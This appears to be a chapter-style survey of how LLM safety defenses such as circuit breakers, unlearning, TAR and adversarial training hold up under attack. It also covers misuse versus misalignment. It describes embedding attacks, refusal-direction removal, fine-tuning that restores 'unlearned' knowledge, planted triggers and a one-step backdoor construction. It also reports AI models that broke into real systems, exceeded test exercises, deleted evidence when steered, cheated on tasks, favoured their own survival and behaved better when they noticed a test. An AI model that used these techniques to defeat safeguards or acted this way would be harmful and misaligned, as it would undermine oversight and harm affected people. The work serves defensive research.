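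In the table, the embedding attack succeeded on only 80.4% of requests against Llama 3 without circuit breakers. That figure should have raised doubts, because an attacker who can set the input vectors to any values should be able to break an ordinary model every time. The search was probably missing about a fifth of the failures even before anyone added a defense.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to this attack. The original optimizer was very sensitive to its step size, so they replaced it with one that uses only the sign of each gradient. They started from a sentence asking for compliance, whereas the original attack started from a row of x's, and the model often gave the compliant opening and then kept writing x's. They also collected 20 answers per request during the search instead of one.

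| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

They did not tune any settings. When they checked answers by hand, they found that the judge model had wrongly rated one as harmful and three as harmless, so it probably didn't inflate the results.

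The last row measures success more generously, counting an attack as successful if even one of 20 answers is harmful. That is fair for an attacker who has the weights, since nobody can stop them from trying again, but it means part of the rise from about half to 100% comes from extra attempts rather than a better search.

The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers. The defense therefore had no measurable effect on this attack's success rate, though it may have made each success take longer.

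Schwinn and Geisler consider embedding attacks mostly relevant to open models and unrealistically strong for testing closed ones, whose users can't enter vectors. They recommend these attacks as a sanity check. If an unlimited attack on the input vectors seems to fail, the tester should suspect that the attack is flawed, just as they should when an image classifier shows signs of gradient masking. Their re-test doesn't show that a chat user can break circuit breakers, but it means the original embedding result is no longer a reason to believe that a chat user can't.

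### People with a chat window

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested circuit breakers against attackers with much less access. They hired experienced testers who saw only the model's replies and could not prefill answers. Up to three testers worked independently on each request, for at most 30 minutes each, with no limit on conversation length. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful.

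The study tested four defended versions of Llama 3 8B on 240 HarmBench requests. In the automated tests, a request counted as broken if any of six single-message attacks worked.

| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa (trains the model to refuse partway through an answer) | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet (circuit breakers combined with related methods) | 0% | 70.4% |

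The 51.7% for circuit breakers matches Schwinn and Geisler's figure by coincidence. Cygnet's 0% comes from its developers' own tests, possibly with different standing instructions, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 70.4%. Still, Cygnet did better than plain circuit breakers against automated attacks and worse against human attackers, so a developer choosing between them on the automated results would probably have picked the one that people broke more often.

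About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one message. Zou and colleagues had said in their limitations section that they focused on single-turn conversations, so these jailbreaks contradict the broader claim in their abstract but not their measurements. The broader claim fails because people normally exchange several messages with a chatbot.

Several testers noted that the circuit breaker model broke down at particular words and that they could avoid this by agreeing on other words first. This may be how they got past the defense. Changing the vocabulary should not have helped if the defense had disrupted every representation of the harmful idea.

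The same sensitivity made the model worse for honest users. One tester reported that even a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. Zou and colleagues had measured a rise in refusals from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 harmless requests from real users, but that is an average over all topics, and the loss in medicine could be much larger.

### What circuit breakers protected against

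Circuit breakers did provide some protection. On Llama 3, they cut the success rate of GCG, an automated attack, from 44.5% to 2.5%, and that of plain harmful requests from 12.4% to 1.2%. They also held up best of the four defenses against human attackers, who needed an average of 14 minutes for each success. They would probably stop a user who copies an old jailbreak from a website.

It is unclear how much these defenses hinder a skilled person, because Li and colleagues did not have people attack the undefended Llama 3. One tester thought the LAT model was only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, but nobody made that comparison for circuit breakers. The defense stopped many attacks if people would have broken the original model 90% of the time, but almost none if they would have broken it 55% of the time.

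Circuit breakers offer little protection against an attacker who has the model's weights. The improved embedding attack always worked, and the defense brought no clear benefit in Hossain and colleagues' tampering tests. It was therefore useful against fewer kinds of attackers than its developers claimed, mainly those who send single messages and don't adapt their methods to the defense.

### Knowledge that a few training steps bring back

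Unlearning is meant to remove harmful knowledge from the model, whereas circuit breakers leave it there and try to prevent its use. One unlearning method, RMU, works much like representation rerouting but pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward a fixed random direction.

Li and colleagues' testers also attacked an RMU version of Llama 3 that was supposed to have lost its hazardous biology knowledge. Working only through a chat window, for 240 hours in total and without biosecurity expertise, they recovered part of that knowledge. The share of questions they recovered answers to was 25.6 percentage points higher than for the six automated attacks combined.

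Fine-tuning quickly restores far more of the unlearned knowledge. Che and colleagues used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, yet they raised biology test scores by more than 30 points for every unlearning method that left the model useful. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples added more than 25 points. Representation rerouting, which best balanced forgetting and general ability (0.96 out of 1 on their measure), also failed.

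Fine-tuning on biology papers could teach a model new facts, although a few dozen examples are unlikely to contain the answers to so many test questions. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose a cleaner test, which is to fine-tune the model on unrelated data. If the model regains the ability, it had probably never lost the underlying information.

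Representation noising (RepNoise) trains a model to turn its activations on harmful questions into noise. Its developers described it as removing harmful information. But in a test, a model trained with RepNoise largely went back to answering harmful questions after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples.

Sometimes a defense fails without any further training of the model. An early model unlearned with a method called TAR scored about 25% on the biology test, about the same as guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's usual chat format and read the answer from the full reply instead of from the probabilities of the letters A to D. The score rose above 45%, so the low score was partly due to the model's trouble with one question format.

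### Defenses against fine-tuning

Developers who publish a model's weights can't prevent fine-tuning, so some have tried to make its effects harmless. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR for this purpose. During training, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks on the model and then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked version still behaves well. In simplified form, the objective is

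$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $a(\theta)$ denotes the weights after the simulated attack $a$, and $\lambda$ sets how much general ability counts. The first term averages over attacks the developer chose, whereas a security claim concerns the worst attack anyone can make.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR in its conclusion as the first method to prove robust under the paper's red-teaming, which consisted of 28 fine-tuning attacks. The abstract claims resistance to hundreds of training steps, while Qi and colleagues report the claim as up to 5,000.

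Qi and colleagues first reran the developers' own attacks with the same code and settings. They changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed, and ran each attack five times. The developers had reported biology scores between the guessing level and about 45% for the three rerun attacks, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, close to Llama 3's score before unlearning. RepNoise failed in the same way, and at two of the three learning rates its worst run was almost as harmful as a model with no defense.

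TAR sometimes withstood attacks because the first few training steps produced enormous gradients, which pushed the weights far off course and damaged the model. An attacker who began with smaller steps avoided this problem and recovered most of the knowledge every time. Much as gradient masking does, TAR had made the harmful model harder to reach with the usual training method, but an attacker could still reach it.

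Only one of Che and colleagues' nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's score by more than 10 points. These results look more favorable to TAR, but the attacks lasted at most 16 steps, compared with 1,000 for Qi and colleagues' attacks. Che and colleagues also found TAR's resistance unremarkable because their TAR models were among those that could barely write fluent English.

Tests by Hossain and colleagues in 2026 confirm that TAR has a small benefit and large side effects. It lowered the worst harmfulness score of Llama 3 by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also reduced the model's score on a demanding knowledge test from about 45% to 18%, partly because the model stopped following the required answer format.

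Hossain and colleagues also tested seven defenses themselves on three base models. On Llama 3 Instruct and Qwen3, four of the seven left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that their defenses survive thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers have found that the best survive several hundred.

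An attacker with the weights doesn't have to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and SEAM against prefilling and "abliteration", neither of which involves training. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Abliteration finds the direction in the activations associated with refusal and edits the weights to remove it. The table gives both attacks' success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of harmful requests.

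| Defense | No attack | Prefilled answer | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

The last column counts a request as broken if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. When Kuo and colleagues chose a single version in advance, the rate was still 58% for SEAM but only 6% for TAR. TAR did offer some resistance in this test, but the edit succeeded against it 83% of the time in another of their experiments, which used the same model and benchmark. The result evidently depends a good deal on the setup.

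In a second experiment, Kuo and colleagues trained a model specifically to withstand the removal of its refusal direction. This reduced the edit's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning remained as effective as before, at 77%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented in 2026, argues more generally that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

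### Four kinds of error

A test covers some set of attacks, $A_{\text{test}}$, and a claim covers another, $A_{\text{claim}}$. If the claim covers everything in the test and more, then

$$\hat{R} \;\le\; R(A_{\text{test}}) \;\le\; R(A_{\text{claim}})$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the worst result that the testers found. A gap at either step makes the defense look safer than it is.

Weak search makes a defense look more robust than it is. The tester uses the right kind of attack but misses failures that the attack could find. Examples include the original embedding attack on circuit breakers and the single fine-tuning runs on RepNoise and TAR. A tester can guard against this by checking that the attack breaks an undefended model, repeating it with different random choices, and reporting the run in which the defense does worst.

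Testing a defense against a fixed set of attacks can overstate its robustness. Of the 28 attacks used to test TAR, 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. More attacks of that kind would not have revealed the weakness that Kuo and colleagues found. Testers have to consider what else an attacker with the same access could do, and design new attacks tailored to the defense.

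A test uses the wrong access level when its attacker can reach different parts of the system than the attacker described in the claim. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering, although Meta was about to publish the weights. Testing a chatbot with only single messages also gives the attacker too little access. The opposite mistake would be to cite the 100% success of embedding attacks as proof that chat users can break a closed model.

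Sound measurements can still lead to claims broader than the test supports. TAR's developers themselves found that LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, largely broke the defense, but their main table gave the average over all 28 attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 27 attacks leave a model's score at 25% and one raises it to 65%. The average is 26.4%, which looks like success, but an attacker needs only the one attack that works. Calling a model "unlearned" because it answers test questions badly is a similar mistake, since its weights may still contain knowledge that it doesn't show in that format.

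### Claims that fit the evidence

Qi and colleagues suggest learning from the way certifiers rate safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't imply that the safe is unbreakable, and a buyer can decide whether 15 minutes is enough. The defenses above could have come with similar statements.

| Defense | What its developers claimed | What the evidence supported |
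|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Prevent harmful output even under powerful unseen attacks | Stop most standard automated attacks sent in a single message. The developers did not test longer conversations, and their embedding attack was too weak to count. |
| Unlearning, including RMU and RepNoise | Removes hazardous knowledge or harmful information | Makes the model do badly on the tested questions in the tested format. A short fine-tuning run may restore the ability. |
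| TAR | Attackers can't remove the safeguard even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps | Withstood most of 28 similar fine-tuning attacks, each run once. LoRA largely broke it. |
| SEAM | Makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model | May deter the kinds of fine-tuning tested. It does not cover edits to the weights that need no training. |

A defense that fails against a strong attack can still be useful against a weaker one. Hossain and colleagues limited their fine-tuning attack to at most 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, which is closer to a customer slipping a few harmful examples into an otherwise ordinary fine-tuning job. They then tuned a defense called Booster against this weaker attack. On Qwen3 8B, Booster reduced the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but on the base version of Llama 3 8B the score was still 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, no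 version of the defense brought the score below 0.82.

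## What "robust" means for misuse and for misalignment

Developers built circuit breakers, unlearning and TAR to stop people from getting harmful outputs from a model, but the case for attacking a model's internals grew out of a worry about models that do harm without being asked. "Robust" means something different in each case, and a test can support a claim of one kind of robustness while providing little evidence about the other.

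### Two claims

A model is robust to misuse if attackers of a stated kind cannot get serious help from it with the effort and money they are willing to spend. It is robust to misalignment if its own dispositions do not lead it to act harmfully in any situation it will encounter. The detective-novel model fails the first standard if a user can easily talk it into naming the murderer. It fails the second if training left it with a tendency to spoil plots, so that it names the murderer unprompted in a conversation about gardening.

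Suppose each attempt costs an attacker $c$ and works with probability $p$, independently of the others. The expected cost of a success is $c/p$, and if $V$ is what the help is worth to the attacker, the misuse claim requires

$$\frac{c}{p} > V$$

for every attacker it covers. If one prompt in 500 works and each takes five minutes to write, the ending costs about 42 hours, and almost anyone would sooner buy the book. Someone who wants a weapon might be willing to spend the 42 hours.

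The misalignment claim involves no attacker, so it has no $V$. If the model is used in $N$ situations and acts harmfully in a share $q$ of them, its developer should expect $Nq$ harmful acts. With a million conversations a day and a $q$ of one in ten million, the developer should expect one harmful act every ten days.

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the input? | Someone looking for an input that works | Ordinary users, outside events and the model's own earlier actions |
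| Do repeated tries matter? | Yes, because the attacker learns from each refusal | Mostly through volume, since more use brings more unusual situations |
| Is one failure tolerable? | Often, if a single answer gives little real help | Not if the act is severe and nobody can undo it |
| What does access mean? | What the attacker can read or change | What the tester can read or change, and what the model can reach with its tools |

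The average $Nq$ can be misleading when failures share a cause. A model that turns harmful after a certain date may not fail for years and then fail in a million conversations on one day. The date affects every copy of the model at once, whereas a successful attack usually affects only the conversations of people who know the trick.

Anthropic reports on misuse and misalignment separately. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. A few weeks earlier, it had raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to any jailbreak.

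Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious. Nobody was attacking the models or trying to cause these incidents, so an attack success rate can't describe them.

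They are also hard to classify. If testers tell a model that a company is fictional, the model may believe them and attack a real company, which would be a factual mistake. If the model noticed that the company was real and carried on, the attack would be stronger evidence about its disposition. A factual mistake is a less plausible explanation in a separate case, where the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organizations.

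A developer can't try every situation, so it usually makes a weaker claim about misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides unknown severe misalignment into pervasive and context-dependent kinds. It argues that the pervasive kind is very unlikely to exist, but only that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low. It lists among its limitations that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. The difference between the two claims is sensible because ordinary testing can catch a tendency that appears everywhere but may never trigger one that depends on a rare context.

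### A jailbroken model that means well

If a user falsely tells the detective-novel model that she wrote the book, has lost the manuscript and needs the last chapter back, and the model names the murderer, it has failed the misuse test, because a story that took two minutes to invent was enough to get the answer. But helping her would have been reasonable if the story had been true, so the failure shows that the model is easily deceived. It is little evidence of what the model does when nobody lies to it.

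Many jailbreaks work without lying to the model. For example, a user translates a request for a nerve agent into Zulu or puts it in a data file, and the model complies, although it would recognize the same request as harmful in plain English. Some researchers see this as evidence about the model's disposition, because it seems to have learned to refuse certain kinds of text without learning the simple rule behind the refusals. Critics respond that people with good values also fall for tricks.

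Testers can partly separate the two cases by removing the deception. If the model stops helping once it learns that the user is not the author, it was helping because of the lie. If it keeps helping after describing the request as dangerous, gullibility is a poor explanation. Even then, a person produced the failure by searching for a working prompt, so the developer still has to find out whether anything similar happens in ordinary use.

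### A model with a hidden trigger

A hidden trigger can invalidate a claim that a model is robust to misuse or to misalignment, depending on who or what supplies the trigger. If an employee plants a secret keyword and sells it, the buyer can misuse the model, even though the model may be very robust against every other attacker. If the trigger is a date, a news event or the factors of RSA-2048, it will eventually appear in the model's input without an attacker putting it there.

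Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models of this kind in "Sleeper Agents" (2024) and then applied standard safety training. According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behavior could survive training on example answers, training on human feedback and adversarial training. In some instances adversarial training made the models better at recognizing their triggers, so they looked safer while keeping the behavior.

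For example, suppose the detective-novel model should keep the ending secret, but someone has trained it to reveal the ending on Tuesdays. The training was sloppy, so the model sometimes reveals it on Mondays and Wednesdays too. Testers who never try a Tuesday find the Monday and Wednesday failures and train the model to stop them. This may remove the behavior entirely or only confine it to Tuesdays, and the measured failure rate drops to zero in both cases.

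Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior on purpose, so their experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces a sleeper agent. It does show that removing the failures testers have found is weak evidence that no others remain. LAT later weakened or removed the effect of several planted triggers without using the trigger keywords, but the trainers knew what bad behavior to look for.

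### Redwood's injury filter

In 2022, two years before "Sleeper Agents", Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research tried to make adversarial training reliable enough for situations where a single failure is too many (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). They define such a situation by a measure of average performance and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in use. They assume that people can recognize a catastrophe when they see one but can't check every output. A developer might pay people to check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions afterwards.

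The experiment used an injury in a story as a stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model was given three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then rejected any sentence it labeled as injuring a character. The system failed when the classifier accepted a sentence in which a character was injured.

The team attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote about 1,500 training examples by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased examples like these to produce about 12,500 more. For the last round, the team gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's score. The contractors wrote about 4,900 examples with it. The tool used white-box access to speed up the search, but every failure it helped find was ordinary text that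 could occur as a real input.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The first two rows measure how much effort an attack takes, which is what the misuse claim is about, and that effort doubled. The last row measures how often the system fails when nobody is attacking it, which did not visibly change, but two failures are too few to tell whether the true rate has halved. The 2,447 injuries came from about 100,000 randomly generated sentences. At two failures per 100,000 sentences, a service that checked a hundred million sentences would let about 2,000 injuries through.

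Most of the filter's reliability came from a strict threshold that was available before any adversarial training. The classifier rejected every sentence it rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury. This threshold discarded about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human raters found the remaining stories about as good as unfiltered ones. A developer whose model has to answer particular questions could not accept losing a quarter of the good answers.

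The team later said that its original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor removed flagrant failures. In about 40 minutes with the tool, a researcher wrote a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, the classifier would have passed as safe more than 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples, most of which probably described injuries. The model had been too small to learn much from the examples. The team also suspected that some of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style.

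Its members also noted that their classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence, even if it was "trying its best", and that a bigger model would fail less often for reasons unrelated to its disposition. They proposed working instead on failures that require skill, such as breaking into a data center and feeding its operators false readings. A model capable of that should also be able to learn not to do it. The injury study is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to find and remove rare errors than about misalignment.

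### When the attacker is another AI system

Developers use some AI systems to train or check others. In training from human feedback, for example, a reward model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that this makes the main model an adversary of the reward model. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, training pushes the main model toward those answers. Gradient descent alone can cause this, without any plan or intention on the main model's part.

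FAR.AI's essay rates the risk that the main AI system will exploit its helper under several methods of training and checking AI. The ratings, which the essay calls subjective, depend on whether the system is able to exploit the helper and whether it has an incentive to. The risk is rated high for training on a learned reward and for schemes in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. It is rated low to medium for training a model to imitate examples, because the model gains nothing by fooling a grader. Tools that only inspect a finished model get the same rating, although a developer who abandons every training run that fails an inspection still creates some pressure to fool the tool by selecting for runs that pass.

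A reward model needs protection even though users never interact with it. During training, the main system can receive scores on an enormous number of its answers and adjust to each one, which is more feedback than almost any chat user gets. A realistic attacker on a reward model therefore has access to its scores and can make a huge number of attempts, so people who favor testing with realistic attackers and people who favor worst-case ones have less to disagree about.

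The attacker doesn't have to be stronger than its target. In an earlier experiment described in the essay, researchers trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Go is one narrow game, but the researchers chose it because they expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit.

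A fooled grader fails in the same way as a misused model, but the system that fools it may be misaligned or may become so as a result. The essay is therefore most worried about helper systems, such as graders, that are easy to exploit. It argues that an aligned main system with exploitable flaws would not necessarily be dangerous, but this argument concerns alignment and does not address the risk of people misusing the system to make weapons. The essay also sets a low bar for calling robustness solved, since attackers may still win limited or temporary advantages as long as they cannot cause a catastrophe. In 2023 it gave a 20% chance that anyone would reach this bar before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would.

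### Steering against awareness of a test

A model that recognizes tests can also mislead its graders without attacking them. If it behaves better whenever it notices a test, its test results come from different situations than those that make up $N$. Developers have used activation steering to estimate the size of this effect.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes the most detailed experiment. Anthropic had noticed that the model remarked on being tested more often as training went on. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which people can label. Features for "fake or suspicious content" and for fiction had grown stronger on the safety-test prompts.

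The researchers then chose 14 vectors that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were features from the autoencoder. The other four were differences between the model's activations on two prompts, such as a sentence saying that the assistant is undergoing testing and one saying that it is having a conversation with a user. For each vector, they steered the model away from it at every token and repeated the safety tests.

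| Test | Voiced awareness, no steering | Harmful acts, no steering | Harmful acts, steered | Older Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations, such as a chance to delete evidence | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

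In the invented temptation scenarios, every vector made the model mention a test less often, but only some made it misbehave. In one scenario, files showed that the assistant had been passing company secrets to students, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the files unobserved. The model normally refused, without mentioning a test, but after steering it deleted them. Unspoken awareness of being tested may therefore have influenced the refusal, though Anthropic notes that the steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning.

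Anthropic concluded that the model's awareness of being tested explains part of its improvement over older versions. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing aims of its own. That seems more like vulnerability to misuse than a hidden goal.

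Later models recognize tests more often. According to the LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. A judge model scored the evidence, which came from interpretability tools. But as cheema reads it, the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behavior, or even in which direction. That estimate matters more than the 43% for a claim about misalignment, since a model could recognize every test and behave no differently.

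Prompts can also change how a model interprets its situation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, with and without an opening line that described the setting as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but it made hardly any difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This is a quick experiment on one task, but it avoids the main doubt about steering because ordinary text produced both states.

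OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Stating only that the agent was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but stating what the evaluation was for had a large effect. A wrong objective moved the results in the opposite direction from the correct one. The line in peralice's experiment also mentioned what the benchmark measured, which may be why it worked. A developer who counts only how often a model notices a test may miss the effect of what the model thinks the test is for.

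Steering results on open models are also mixed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models favored their own survival and found that suppressing awareness of the test did not increase this bias. In the reverse experiment, on Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, inducing awareness lowered the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. The unsteered model used words associated with awareness in only 0.8% of its answers, so the first intervention may have had very little to suppress.

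### Revealed or created behavior

People disagree about what it shows when a model misbehaves under steering. Supporters of internal attacks argue that an aligned model should be hard to push into harm, because many things support its good behavior. They expect a deceptive model to need a smaller push, because it already contains the harmful behavior and only has to switch to it.

Skeptics reply that strong enough steering can create the behavior it is meant to reveal. Any capable model has what it needs to cause harm. To defend a company against a hostile agent, for instance, a model has to predict what such an agent would do, and steering could turn that prediction into action. Mishra and colleagues' steering broke every model they tried, though no one supposes that all of them were secretly malicious. Their steering also almost always produces internal states that no prompt can produce.

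Both arguments are about a ratio. If $F$ is a failure under steering, then

$$\frac{P(\text{misaligned}\mid F)}{P(\text{aligned}\mid F)} = \frac{P(\text{misaligned})}{P(\text{aligned})} \times \frac{P(F\mid\text{misaligned})}{P(F\mid\text{aligned})}$$

In a hypothetical example, a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is misaligned and applies a push that breaks 90% of misaligned models. If the push also breaks 80% of aligned models, a failure raises the tester's estimate only to 5.6%. If it breaks 5% of aligned models, the estimate rises to 49%. As the push gets stronger, both rates approach 100% and a failure provides less and less evidence of misalignment. The supporters are right about small pushes if those pushes break misaligned models at a much higher rate than aligned ones, and a control experiment is meant to estimate the ratio between the two rates.

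Random vectors test whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with ten randomly chosen feature vectors, scaled to the same length as the other feature vectors, and saw no harmful acts on the invented temptations. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain a rate of 8% or 9%, though one or two failures in a hundred could still be chance. The control doesn't fully cover the four vectors made from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic didn't standardize their length.

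Matching the steering vectors' sizes makes the comparison fair. For example, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scales the vector at each layer to the average length of the model's activations there and multiplies it by a chosen strength, so a strength of 0.2 means a fifth of the typical activation length in any of the study's six models. Vectors of equal length can still differ in effect, because a push may change little if the model's later layers hardly use its direction. Testers could also match vectors by how much they disrupt harmless tasks.

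Comparing a vector with random ones can't rule out that it carries more than its label suggests. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction labeled as awareness of tests might also contain some ethical caution, so subtracting it would remove both. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that, in one open model, steering with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised awareness of tests about as much as steering with features related to scheming. Someone who had tried only the scheming features might have reported a special link between scheming and awareness. A meaningful vector from an unrelated topic is therefore a stricter control than a random one.

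A model known to be benign would come closest to settling whether the vectors reveal harmful behavior or create it, because it would show the rate at which they break aligned models. No developer has a frontier model that everyone knows to be benign, but researchers can train two copies of one model, plant a harmful tendency in only one, and apply the same vectors to both at increasing strengths. If the copy with the planted tendency fails at much lower strengths, the method can reveal harmful behavior at those strengths. If both copies fail at about the same strength, the method probably creates the behavior. The copies should be close relatives, because Gupta and colleagues found that vectors carry over between versions of one model but seldom between unrelated models.

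Anthropic's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't serve this purpose, because nobody steered the older model. The same card has a more useful comparison with an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers did steer. It misbehaved more than the finished model, and on the invented temptations it sometimes exceeded Sonnet 4's rate. If steering alone had caused the harmful acts, the two snapshots should have responded similarly. The difference suggests that later training made the model less willing to do harm, but neither snapshot is known to be benign, so how much steering an aligned model should withstand remains unknown.

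### One gradient step

In an experiment with unusually good controls, *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) changed a model's weights instead of using a steering vector. The paper proved that a model can pass every black-box test and still turn harmful after one step of training on harmless data.

The idea already works in a model with two weights, which multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. One version has weights 1 and 1, another has 10 and 0.1. The product is 1 in both, so they give the same output for every input. Suppose that the product keeps a refusal in place, and that one training step of size $\alpha$ tries to lower it slightly, with a gradient $g$ such that $\alpha g = 0.01$. The step changes each weight in proportion to the other:

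$$w_1 \to w_1 - \alpha g\, w_2, \qquad w_2 \to w_2 - \alpha g\, w_1$$

In the first version, both weights become 0.99, and their product barely changes, to 0.98. In the second version, $w_1$ becomes 9.999, but $w_2$ falls from 0.1 to 0, so the product is 0 and the refusal is gone.

Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They replace $W_2W_1$ with $(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. $A$ cancels in the output but not in the gradient, and with enough spare parameters they can choose $A$ so that one gradient step makes the model give a forbidden answer of their choice. Their theorem covers any set of forbidden answers and, under mild conditions, any training data. Querying the model before that step can't reveal the change, however many queries are used, because its answers are identical to the original model's. The more spare parameters a model has, the more forbidden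 answers they can hide in it.

For real language models they used training instead of the exact construction. The training objective was

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;\text{good answers}) + \mathcal{L}\big(\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;\text{harmless data});\ \text{bad answers}\big)$$

The first term rewards good behavior now, and the second rewards bad behavior after one step of size $\eta$ on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. "Safe" is the share of safe responses to a list of harmful requests, and "trivia" is the share of quiz questions answered correctly. The trivia share fell when the model began to lie.

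| Data for the single step | Unmodified model, safe | Fragile model, safe | Fragile model, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step | 97.5% | 95.4% | 54.9% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Other Alpaca examples | 97.3% | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% | 52.6% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 97.5% | 92.3% | 54.9% |

The second column is the control that most steering experiments lack. An ordinary model received the same step and hardly changed, so the step released something that the earlier training had put there rather than creating the harmful behavior by itself. This reasoning stops working with a step ten times larger, because an unmodified Mistral model then broke down altogether and its result could not have served as a comparison.

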